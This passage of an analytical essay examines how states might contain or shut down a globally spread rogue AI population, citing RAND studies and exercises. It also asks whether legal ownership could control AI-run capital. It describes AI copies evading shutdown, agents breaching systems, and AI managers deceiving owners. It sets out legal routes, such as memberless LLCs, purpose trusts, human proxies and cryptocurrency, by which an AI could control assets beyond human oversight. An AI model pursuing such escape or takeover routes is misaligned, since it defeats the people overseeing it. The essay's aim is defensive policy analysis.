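Those would run about 16 million copies. Better software or newer chips would raise that limit, and a host state that could still buy chips legally might remove it.

The five million copies would have less trouble with power and repairs, since people around them would still be running power stations and repairing servers. Technicians in a willing state would go to work as usual, and those at a hidden cluster might not know that anything was wrong.

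### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Shutting down anything close to 95% would require the cooperation of both the United States and China. Their first formal AI talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, said China tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, after Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, officials were again discussing an emergency channel.

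The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe these plans in nearly the same words. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specializes in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorized access to computers in either country could trigger a warning. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious one must be before they tell the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Either threshold could miss an AI population that was quietly renting servers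 and harming nobody.

The channel's most immediate use may be to stop the two countries from blaming each other. In an article quoted by The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if an American company's agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. Similarly, if the Americans asked Beijing to shut down a Chinese data center, Beijing would have to decide whether the danger was real or the Americans wanted to hobble a competitor. Sharing convincing evidence might reveal company secrets or American spying.

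Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

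A channel can also close when relations are bad. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and it was little used even after the two countries agreed in late 2023 to reopen it. An AI population that wanted to keep the two governments from cooperating would have reason to provoke such a quarrel.

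Export controls could keep new chips away from a haven, but the United States has aimed them at China. A rule announced on November 16 requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centers there. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A similar rule could slow an AI population's growth in a country that sheltered it, but would not remove the chips already there. The current rule has also annoyed China, whose help the United States would need most, and China has threatened countermeasures.

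At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, AI researchers from China, the United States and other countries called for emergency preparedness agreements, under which national safety authorities would register models, report incidents and commit to contingency plans. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments needed only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Neighboring countries can detect radiation that drifts over their borders, but a copied AI model may leave them nothing to measure. States that wanted to shut down a rogue AI together would have to agree beforehand on what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could ask for one, and how the others could check that it had happened.

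## Measures of last resort against an AI spread across the world

A crisis might come before states agree on any of this, and one state might then have to act alone. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a RAND paper, Vermeer considered what the United States could do by itself at short notice. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, that it was about to do catastrophic harm to people and the US government, and that it might be able to run without human maintainers.

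Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, and non-technical ones, such as deterring the AI or persuading it to stop. He set aside missile strikes and microwave weapons because he doubted anyone could use them globally. That left nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI sent to fight the rogue one. He was therefore studying an especially hard case. An AI population that still needed tens of millions of human workers would be vulnerable to much milder measures.

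### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse. The fastest part of the pulse creates sudden voltages in anything that conducts electricity. It peaks at about 50,000 volts per meter, which could put 500 volts across a one-centimeter wire, and modern processors run on about one volt. A slower part can damage the power grid. In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometers above the Pacific. Some streetlights went out in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometers away, but most electrical equipment on the islands kept working.

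To produce the strongest fields on the ground, the weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometers up. The pulse could then reach more than a million square kilometers, but Vermeer estimates that the field would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 detonations

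Covering all of it would take 1,500 explosions. They also could not happen all at once, because each one ionizes the air, which has to recover before the next. Nobody knows how long that takes, and the AI could use the time to respond.

Buildings would protect many of the chips from an electromagnetic pulse. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the field to about a tenth, and concrete and masonry give less but still significant protection. Vermeer thinks the big computing facilities that would be the main targets may be especially well shielded, and that only a real pulse could show how much damage it would do. Power lines are more exposed, but losing the grid would hurt people as well as the AI.

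The pulse would therefore make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or stored backups, people could destroy their own communications and power supply and still face the AI afterwards.

Other nuclear states might also retaliate. They would see American missiles launching and their own infrastructure failing, which would look like the start of a nuclear war. Washington could warn them first, but convincing them would take the diplomacy that acting alone was supposed to avoid. Using a few weapons against known data centers would lower the risk somewhat, but Vermeer points out that officials who knew where the AI was running could cut the power there instead. He concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

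### Shutting down the internet

A rogue AI could use the internet to copy itself and coordinate its copies, so another option is to shut down the internet. The internet has no single off switch because it consists of many thousands of separately run networks. These networks use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws its announcements, the others can no longer route data to it. Facebook accidentally withdrew its announcements in October 2021 and was unreachable for about six hours. In January 2011, Egypt's government ordered a handful of internet providers to withdraw theirs, and most of the country was offline for five days.

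Doing this worldwide would require controlling nearly all of the "Tier 1" networks, the largest carriers, at once, and many of them are outside the United States. Other networks monitor for unusual routing changes and might automatically reverse or block them, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

Vermeer thinks the domain name system (DNS) might be an easier target. It translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and it depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organizations. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. If all 13 servers went down, stored copies of their records would keep most names working for about a day. After that, people would have trouble reaching almost anything online. The AI might be barely affected, because a program can store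 the numerical addresses and use them directly.

Cutting physical connections would be harder to evade. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 sites where networks exchange traffic, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But a more thorough disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world, and satellites and technology companies' private cables would still carry some data.

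Reducing connection speeds would slow copying more than coordination. The one-terabyte model that takes 13 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but a 1,000-word message would still arrive in a fraction of a second. A partial shutdown might therefore stop an AI from spreading quickly to new machines while leaving existing copies able to plan together.

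Shutting down the internet also wouldn't delete any copies of the AI. People would still have to find and remove them, and organize the search without the internet. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services, traffic systems, armed forces and the control systems of power and water companies would lose connections they rely on. Vermeer expects massive economic harm if nobody has prepared for this, and expects the harm to people to depend on which services fail and for how long.

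### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's third option is to release software that spreads from computer to computer as the rogue AI does. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and waste their processing time, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

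Nobody has built either of these for use against a rogue AI. The vermin would have to break into computers that the AI was defending, and change themselves faster than it learned to remove them. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the AI might find the switch and use it first.

A hunter/killer AI would need enough skill and independence to beat an adaptable rogue AI while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. It could lose if it had to wait for human permission and its opponent didn't, but it could become a second rogue AI if it were allowed to act freely. Its advantage would be computing power, since its owners could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI relied on hacked machines. That advantage would be smaller against an AI population that had rented its servers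 legally.

Even a simple self-spreading program built to remove another has caused damage, with no intelligent opponent trying to turn it against its makers. In August 2003, an unknown programmer released Welchia, a computer worm that broke into Windows machines, deleted another worm called Blaster, and tried to install the Microsoft update that blocked Blaster. Welchia's traffic clogged networks, and that September it knocked out the system the US State Department used to check visa applicants.

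Vermeer calls AI tools highly speculative but still thinks they are more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown. He suggests using the measures in layers, with AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to stop the surviving AIs from spreading, and nuclear pulses only if everything else fails. The tools have to come before the shutdown because a hunter AI needs the network to reach its targets.

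### The Robot Insurgency exercises

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) studied how American officials might respond to such a crisis by running a tabletop exercise, "Robot Insurgency", four times from spring 2025. Each two-hour run was designed for 10 to 16 players, who acted as senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one official took part in the third run, and all the players in the fourth were officials.

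In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players don't know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, without communicating or revealing their goals.

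Attribution caused the most difficulty. Players who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to ready forces around Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both. The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of military communications.

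The week between turns was generous, since OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, even though it had the agents' records. A government would start with less information, and its military might meanwhile be preparing to fight the wrong opponent.

The players also wanted to shut down dangerous machines but didn't know which ones were vulnerable, or whether the government could shut them down. Private companies own most of them, and many come from abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines. In the second turn of every run, players wanted to attack the AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many said that present capabilities would not be enough, and that if a rogue AI had spread this far, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

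Players in two runs discussed what ordinary citizens should do. Some thought the government might ask people to destroy machines that could be dangerous, which would be one way to use humans' advantage in numbers. Others worried that crowds would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

An exercise like this is a good way to learn what decision-makers would want to know and which plans they lack. Players in all four runs wanted faster attribution, and the groups were quite different, so this is probably more than one group's preoccupation. But an exercise can't show how likely the scenario is or whether a countermeasure would work. Smith and colleagues wrote the second turn in advance, so the AI spread around the world whatever the players had advised in the first. The players' pessimism was partly a reaction to that premise. Their pessimism also isn't independent support for Vermeer's conclusions,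 since he helped to write the report on the exercises.

### What it would take to "just unplug it"

Unplugging a dangerous AI would largely work if it ran on one machine in one building, which is usually what people who suggest it are imagining. If AI copies were spread across the world, someone would have to find them before cutting their power. Vermeer's global measures are meant to avoid that search by targeting computers or networks everywhere, including the ones people need.

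They would also have to be extremely thorough. Suppose a measure deleted 99% of the copies and the survivors could still find machines to run on. The population would be back to its old size after

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings

Deleting 99.99% of the AI copies would leave a population that needed only 13.3 doublings to recover. Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions might slow this regrowth by destroying computers, but people would need new computers too, and a copy stored on a disk could start spreading again once they had built them.

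Some American politicians want to require kill switches on advanced AI. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that the idea has support in both parties and from some of the industry, but that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems. A kill switch could work well while the developer controls the machines, but it would be much less effective on models that anyone can download, because whoever runs a copy can remove the switch.

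A measure that fails to eradicate an AI could still give governments time to respond. A few days of disrupted connections might let them find and disconnect many of the copies, if they had already agreed how to work together. Vermeer thinks rapid local and national action, planned with other countries in advance, would be more useful than anything the United States could do alone. His paper is good evidence against relying on a single global off switch, but it didn't test a coordinated shutdown by many states.

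### Government plans in 2026

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. The guidance contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls it the first government effort of its kind.

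NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to adopt several practices that could help keep an AI from spreading: restricting any channel through which an agent could copy its own model, building ways to stop agents quickly, holding drills, and checking that containment works before restarting. This advice is for a company whose agents are still on machines it controls, and does not cover what a government should do if it finds copies running in dozens of countries. Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves the victims of such incidents exposed.

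A broader American plan may follow. On October 4, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton has said a central priority is how companies report incidents and how industry and government respond, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. His job includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. That wording could cover anything from a hacked website to the crisis in the RAND exercises. In December, Wasinger and Yang's *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (2026) urged the task force to prepare for the extreme case as well.

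## Whether owning AI-produced capital means controlling it

Owning AI systems and the factories they run is an ordinary way for people to control them, available long before an emergency. If humans own everything an AI population produces, a larger AI population might only make its owners richer. But ownership can hold AI systems in check only if the machines and the people around them follow the owner's orders.

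### What owners can do

The law currently treats an AI system as property, like a truck. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein write that the company that owns a system may therefore copy, change, restrict or delete it, and that courts and police will back the company against anyone who interferes. The company also owns all the system's time and earnings.

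Software can already make contracts, but only on someone else's behalf. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. It recognizes contracts made by automated agents but doesn't treat the agents as legal persons. If an AI buys a warehouse, the warehouse therefore belongs to the person or firm the AI works for. That owner can sell the warehouse, sue a tenant who doesn't pay, and replace the AI with a competitor's product.

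In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel consider who would hold wealth under such rules once machines did all the work. Today, part of every new fortune goes to founders and early employees, which keeps past investors from owning everything. When the entrepreneurs are AI systems, they will have owners too, and their profits will go to whoever supplied the capital. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with the people who are richest when automation arrives, or with their heirs, and especially with those who save the most. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a simpler version in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers and earns the same return, so shares of wealth stay about where they were.

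In both versions humans keep the capital, but most humans may have little of it. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the writer L Rudolf L expects AI that replaces labor to entrench existing powers and give society less reason to care about people. Ownership could protect a few rich families from an AI population and do very little for everyone else.

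### Owners who depend on managers

For a long time, owning a company has not meant running it. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest US corporations outside finance. They classed 44% of these companies, with 58% of the group's wealth, as controlled by their managers, because no shareholder had a large enough stake to dominate. A shareholder with a tiny stake gains almost nothing by studying the business closely, while the managers work on it every day.

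Owners can still defeat management when they organize. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 held about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares and persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. It had audited accounts to work from, and experienced oil and energy executives to nominate.

Shareholders of a company run by AI might not control it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that AI managers would know more than their investors, act faster, coordinate better with one another, and work in new industries that outsiders barely understand. In practice, he writes, owners' power is mostly limited to stopping the worst abuses. He thinks human disempowerment could become irreversible while people still owned most of the economy.

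Dismissal is also a weaker threat when the managers are AI systems. A board that fires a human chief executive can hire somebody with different interests and a reputation to protect, but the candidates to replace an AI may be copies of the same model, or other models trained on much the same data. Replacing one copy with another would not correct a fault in the model itself.

The concentration of wealth that Trammell and Patel predict could help owners control their capital. Someone who owns a whole company has far more reason to check on its managers than someone who owns a thousandth of it. But an AI population trying to take the company from a sole owner would have only one person to deceive, bribe or frighten.

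### What happened to the landowners

Millidge's main historical comparison is with the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class owned most of the land, which made up nearly all capital, and also controlled politics. Industry needed enormous investment, so these families should have been well placed to own the factories and railways too, but within a century or two they had lost most of their importance.

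He explains that they owned the old kind of capital and had trouble buying the new kind. A landowner knew what a field would yield and could charge a tenant nearly all of the surplus as rent. But the landowner didn't know how profitable a cotton mill would be on the same site, so he had to charge the mill owner much less, and the mill owner kept the difference and built another mill. Landowners could have solved this by investing in everything, but most growth was in new firms that outsiders could hardly find. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* makes the same point about today's index funds, which miss nearly all start-ups.

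Some aristocrats kept their wealth, and some did not resist the rise of industry. The Grosvenor family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, because the land became more valuable and the British state kept protecting the family's title to it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that the aristocracy was never a single class with one interest. The same is true of human owners today, which makes the comparison more worrying, because a landowner who leased a site to a mill gained from the deal while helping to displace his class.

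A more important difference is that mill owners were legal persons who could own their mills and keep the profits, while an AI's profits belong to its owner. Millidge assumes "independent AI agents" that accumulate their own capital, whereas Trammell and Patel assume that every AI entrepreneur has an owner. Most of their disagreement about who ends up with the capital comes from these different assumptions. Millidge sees little direct economic reason to build independent agents, but he expects some to appear because of mistakes, hostile people, or companies that give AI a bit more freedom each year.

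The Merovingian kings of the Franks are a closer parallel to delegation than the aristocracy is. They left government to officials called mayors of the palace, who made the decisions for several generations while the kings kept the title. In 751 one of the mayors, Pepin, deposed the last Merovingian king and became king himself.

### Nexperia

A 2025 dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, showed how quickly legal ownership, management and state power can separate. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and makes simple chips in huge numbers, many of them for cars.

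On September 30, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, which let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. The next day, at the request of other Nexperia executives, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech. On October 7 the court placed nearly all of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer vote those shares or choose who ran it.

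The Dutch authorities did not gain control of the whole company either. On October 4 China banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, where the company packaged most of the chips it made in Europe. Managers in China told their staff to take instructions from them, not from the Netherlands, and headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to the plant. Carmakers began running short of chips, and Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico. China began allowing some exports again in November, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19, but the court's measures remained in force.

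Wingtech's title was valid throughout, but it gave the company little control in Nijmegen because the Dutch state would not enforce it. The court's orders had little effect in Dongguan because the staff there followed managers whom the Chinese state supported.

The Dutch half of the story is encouraging because a court removed Nexperia's chief executive in a day and its owner's votes in a week, and it could presumably do the same to a company whose AI managers had become dangerous. But the court acted because Nexperia executives came forward with evidence and some of them were ready to take over. A company run entirely by AI would have no such executives. It might resemble Dongguan more, with the systems on site continuing as before despite orders from headquarters, until somebody went in and switched them off.

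### Whether AI systems would defend property law

If enforcement matters this much, human owners would be safer with AI systems that wanted courts to enforce title. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that they might. He compares planning for the distant future to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and needs the locals to respect his savings, but he doesn't need them to share his tastes. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, Hanson thinks human "retirement income" could buy a comfortable life in a very strange world.

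*Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the objection that a creature able to take a person's property would seem to gain by doing so whenever the property is worth more than the cost of the theft plus whatever the person might have produced with it. Its author had assumed that law would stop protecting people once AI was far more powerful than they were, but later became less sure. Hanson argues that the theft has a further cost, because every AI that relies on contracts would then have to wonder whether its own property will be next.

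That extra cost is small if the robbers can draw a clear line between themselves and their victims. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia gave the land to white settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the US Army forced the Cherokee out. American property law kept working well for the settlers, who had no reason to expect the same treatment. The line between humans and AI systems would be at least as clear.

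Salib and Goldstein think the current rules make conflict likely, because an AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose if the legal order collapses. They would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. No court could enforce a promise of peace after a successful attack, so they rely on small deals, such as a vaccine in exchange for some computing time.

Salib and Goldstein support this with a game between humans and AIs. If one side attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein then let the two sides trade, with each gaining 3 per deal. After 1,667 deals each has more than 5,000, so peaceful trade leaves each side better off than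 a successful attack would.

The result is less secure than it looks, partly because the paper leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. According to the paper, including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But if each deal is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, the value of all future deals can never exceed 3/*r*, which is more than 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06%. With a deal every day, the players could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace. With a deal every month, the limit is about 0.7% a year, and a more impatient player would attack however long the trade might last. Peace therefore needs trade that is large or frequent compared with what an attacker could seize, or gains that grow quickly.

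Attacking is also still the best response to an attack. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a player should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Property rights for AIs would give both sides something to lose but would not make them trust each other.

Some evidence suggests that a financial stake changes how people behave. In a randomized trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, the participants were human, and neither side could have run the other's economy without the other's people.

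Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if humans have nothing to offer. AIs might buy land and minerals from people, but only until they had all they wanted. After that, human work would have to be worth something to them, even if they were better at all of it. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 of legal work. In the same way, an AI short of chips might hire people to look after its servers and save its computing time for something more valuable. But people need energy to live, as they do not need AI chips, so an AI short of energy would have reason to take the power stations and let people "starve in the dark". In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might prolong the peace with a system set to destroy valuable resources if AIs ever took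 over.

The two legal protections for human owners therefore conflict. If AI systems can't own anything, humans own all the capital, but the systems have no stake in the law. Letting them own property gives them a stake but also makes them the independent competitors that Millidge warns about.

### How an AI could come to own itself

Governments could deliberately let AI systems own property by making them legal persons. Chesterman notes that the law already recognizes temples in India and a river in New Zealand as persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The idea went no further, and in 2020 the Parliament said AI systems did not need legal personality. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could grant AI systems personality but none has to, and that all should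 refrain for now. He worries less about AI growing rich than about companies using AI's legal personality to avoid blame. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell victims to sue the car, which owns nothing.

Some American states have closed this route. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also forbid AI systems to own property or manage companies. But one willing government might be enough to reopen the route. Chesterman expects other states to recognize a legal person that one of them has created, as they do with foreign corporations.

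An AI might not need legal personhood if it could control an entity that already has it. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how to do this with a limited liability company, a common American business form whose owners are called members. Somebody sets up the company as its only member, writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides, puts money into the company, and then resigns. The company still owns its bank account, but the AI decides how to spend the money, and no human has the right to overrule it.

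Bayern's plan works only if a company can survive without members. Delaware law dissolves such a company unless somebody steps in, normally within 90 days. Many other states have a similar rule, and Bayern argues that in some of them the operating agreement can override it. Critics reply that legislators never intended this and that a judge would find a way to refuse to allow it. A court could also order the company to dissolve, but only if someone noticed and complained.

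A trust is another possibility. The trustee, who holds the property, must be a legal person, so software cannot do the job. But several states allow trusts that serve a purpose instead of a beneficiary, so the trust may not need an owner in the usual sense. In 2022 the founder of the clothing company Patagonia and his family gave all its voting shares to such a trust, whose purpose is to protect the company's values. A trust could likewise have the purpose of keeping an AI system running, with a human trustee who followed the system's advice. The trustee would have a legal duty to use his own judgment, but it is hard to see who would sue to enforce it.

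The simplest way for an AI to control capital is through a human ally, like those Karnofsky describes, who owns the company and signs whatever the AI gives him. This requires no unusual law. Ancient Rome had a similar arrangement, the *peculium*, a fund that legally belonged to a master but that his slave managed, sometimes as a substantial business. An AI could also hold cryptocurrency without a bank or a human partner, since anyone who knows the secret key can spend the coins. Goldstein suggests in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AIs could use cryptocurrencies to pool resources without any government's help, and that very large AI corporations might eventually rival states. This wealth is safest from humans while it stays digital, because a court can still order the seizure of a warehouse bought with the coins.

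### How long dilution would take

Suppose AI systems already control 1% of the world's wealth through arrangements like these, and that their wealth grows faster than everyone else's by δ a year. The ratio of AI-controlled to human-controlled wealth starts at 1 to 99 and after *t* years is

*e*^(δ*t*)/99

The two are equal when this reaches one, after ln(99)/δ years.

| AI-controlled share of wealth | Years if δ = 0.05 | Years if δ = 0.25 |
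|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 10 |
| 50% | 92 | 18 |
| 90% | 136 | 27 |

As with robot production, the starting point matters less than the growth rate. Starting at 0.01% instead of 1% would only double the time to parity. Limiting AI to a small initial share would therefore delay parity, but a tax or rule that reduced δ to zero would stop the process.

Millidge describes dilution as a leak, and argues that if human owners lose even 1% of the value to AIs in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically. This is true, but the decline may be very slow. Suppose a fraction *ℓ* of the growth on human wealth leaks to AI systems, whose wealth grows as fast as the economy. The human share then halves each time the economy has doubled 1/*ℓ* times. With a 1% leak that takes 100 doublings, which is more growth than the Earth could hold, while with a 50% leak it takes two. Millidge thinks established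 owners have historically captured less than half of the value in periods like this, and in an economy that doubled every year, a leak that size would halve the human share within two years. His conclusion depends on a large leak, which is hard to get while the law gives an AI's earnings to its owner. He expects the transition to last decades or even centuries, with most people living better than they do now.

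Delegation can happen much faster. If the owners of half of all human wealth let AI systems make their investment decisions, the share under AI control would go from 1% to 50.5% without any change in ownership. Many savers already delegate such decisions to fund managers, who vote the shares their funds hold. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business replaced the outside firms that advised it on those votes with its own AI tool. Trammell and Patel assume that in a fully automated economy the best AI advisers will make all the investment decisions. So although they forecast that humans will continue to own nearly everything, their assumption implies that humans will decide very little about how to invest it.

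An owner can take a decision back from an adviser more easily than he can recover lost wealth, if he knows something is wrong and has someone else to ask. But he may get less warning, because delegation would leave ownership records unchanged, while dilution would appear in company accounts and tax records for years before it became dangerous.

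## States and firms that need fewer people

Most people own little capital, so their influence over companies and governments comes mainly from their work, taxes, spending and votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose this influence even if no AI system tried to take power.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues offer two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly give people something close to what they want. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these institutions can't run without people. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers and taxpayers has to keep them fairly content. This dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that can run without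 people.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Labor's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century, though by some measures it has fallen several points since about 2000. The two figures are connected because people earn most of their spending money by doing useful work. If AI cut labor's share to 20%, households would need 50 of the 80 points that went to capital to keep spending 70% of GDP, leaving aside taxes and saving. They could receive that money, but they would then depend on owning shares or on the state's willingness to pay them.

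Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do nearly all mental work, including the new jobs people would move to. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that mostly don't apply to AI. Once students and firms expect AI to take over an occupation, they have less reason to invest in training for it, which makes replacement more likely.

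Governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated forces could replace soldiers and police who might refuse orders. Elections could continue, but politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. A government would also risk less by ignoring voters who paid little tax and could no longer threaten a strike or a revolt.

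The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to hold them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, a belief could spread however badly it served people.

### How one loss leads to another

States regulate markets and public opinion influences states, so these institutions might correct each other, but companies and governments can also use the same channels against the public. For decades, tobacco companies spent money to influence the law and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make further replacement easier, and the added profits would give them more to spend on both.

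Remedies can move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the government just as it stops needing them.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people get richer but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction. The worse outcome requires more assumptions, because AI systems would have to spend large sums for themselves, or for owners who had lost control of them, and the law currently gives an AI's earnings to its owner. The case for a loss of influence is therefore considerably stronger than the case for extinction.

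### States that live on oil

Some governments already need little from their citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on outside income, usually from oil. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep elites and the army loyal. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the comparison to AI. The curse in the title is that powerful actors would lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, much as some resource-rich states neglect their citizens.

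Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect began only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If they are right, the danger comes from governments collecting the money, and taxing AI to solve the problem could create the same danger.

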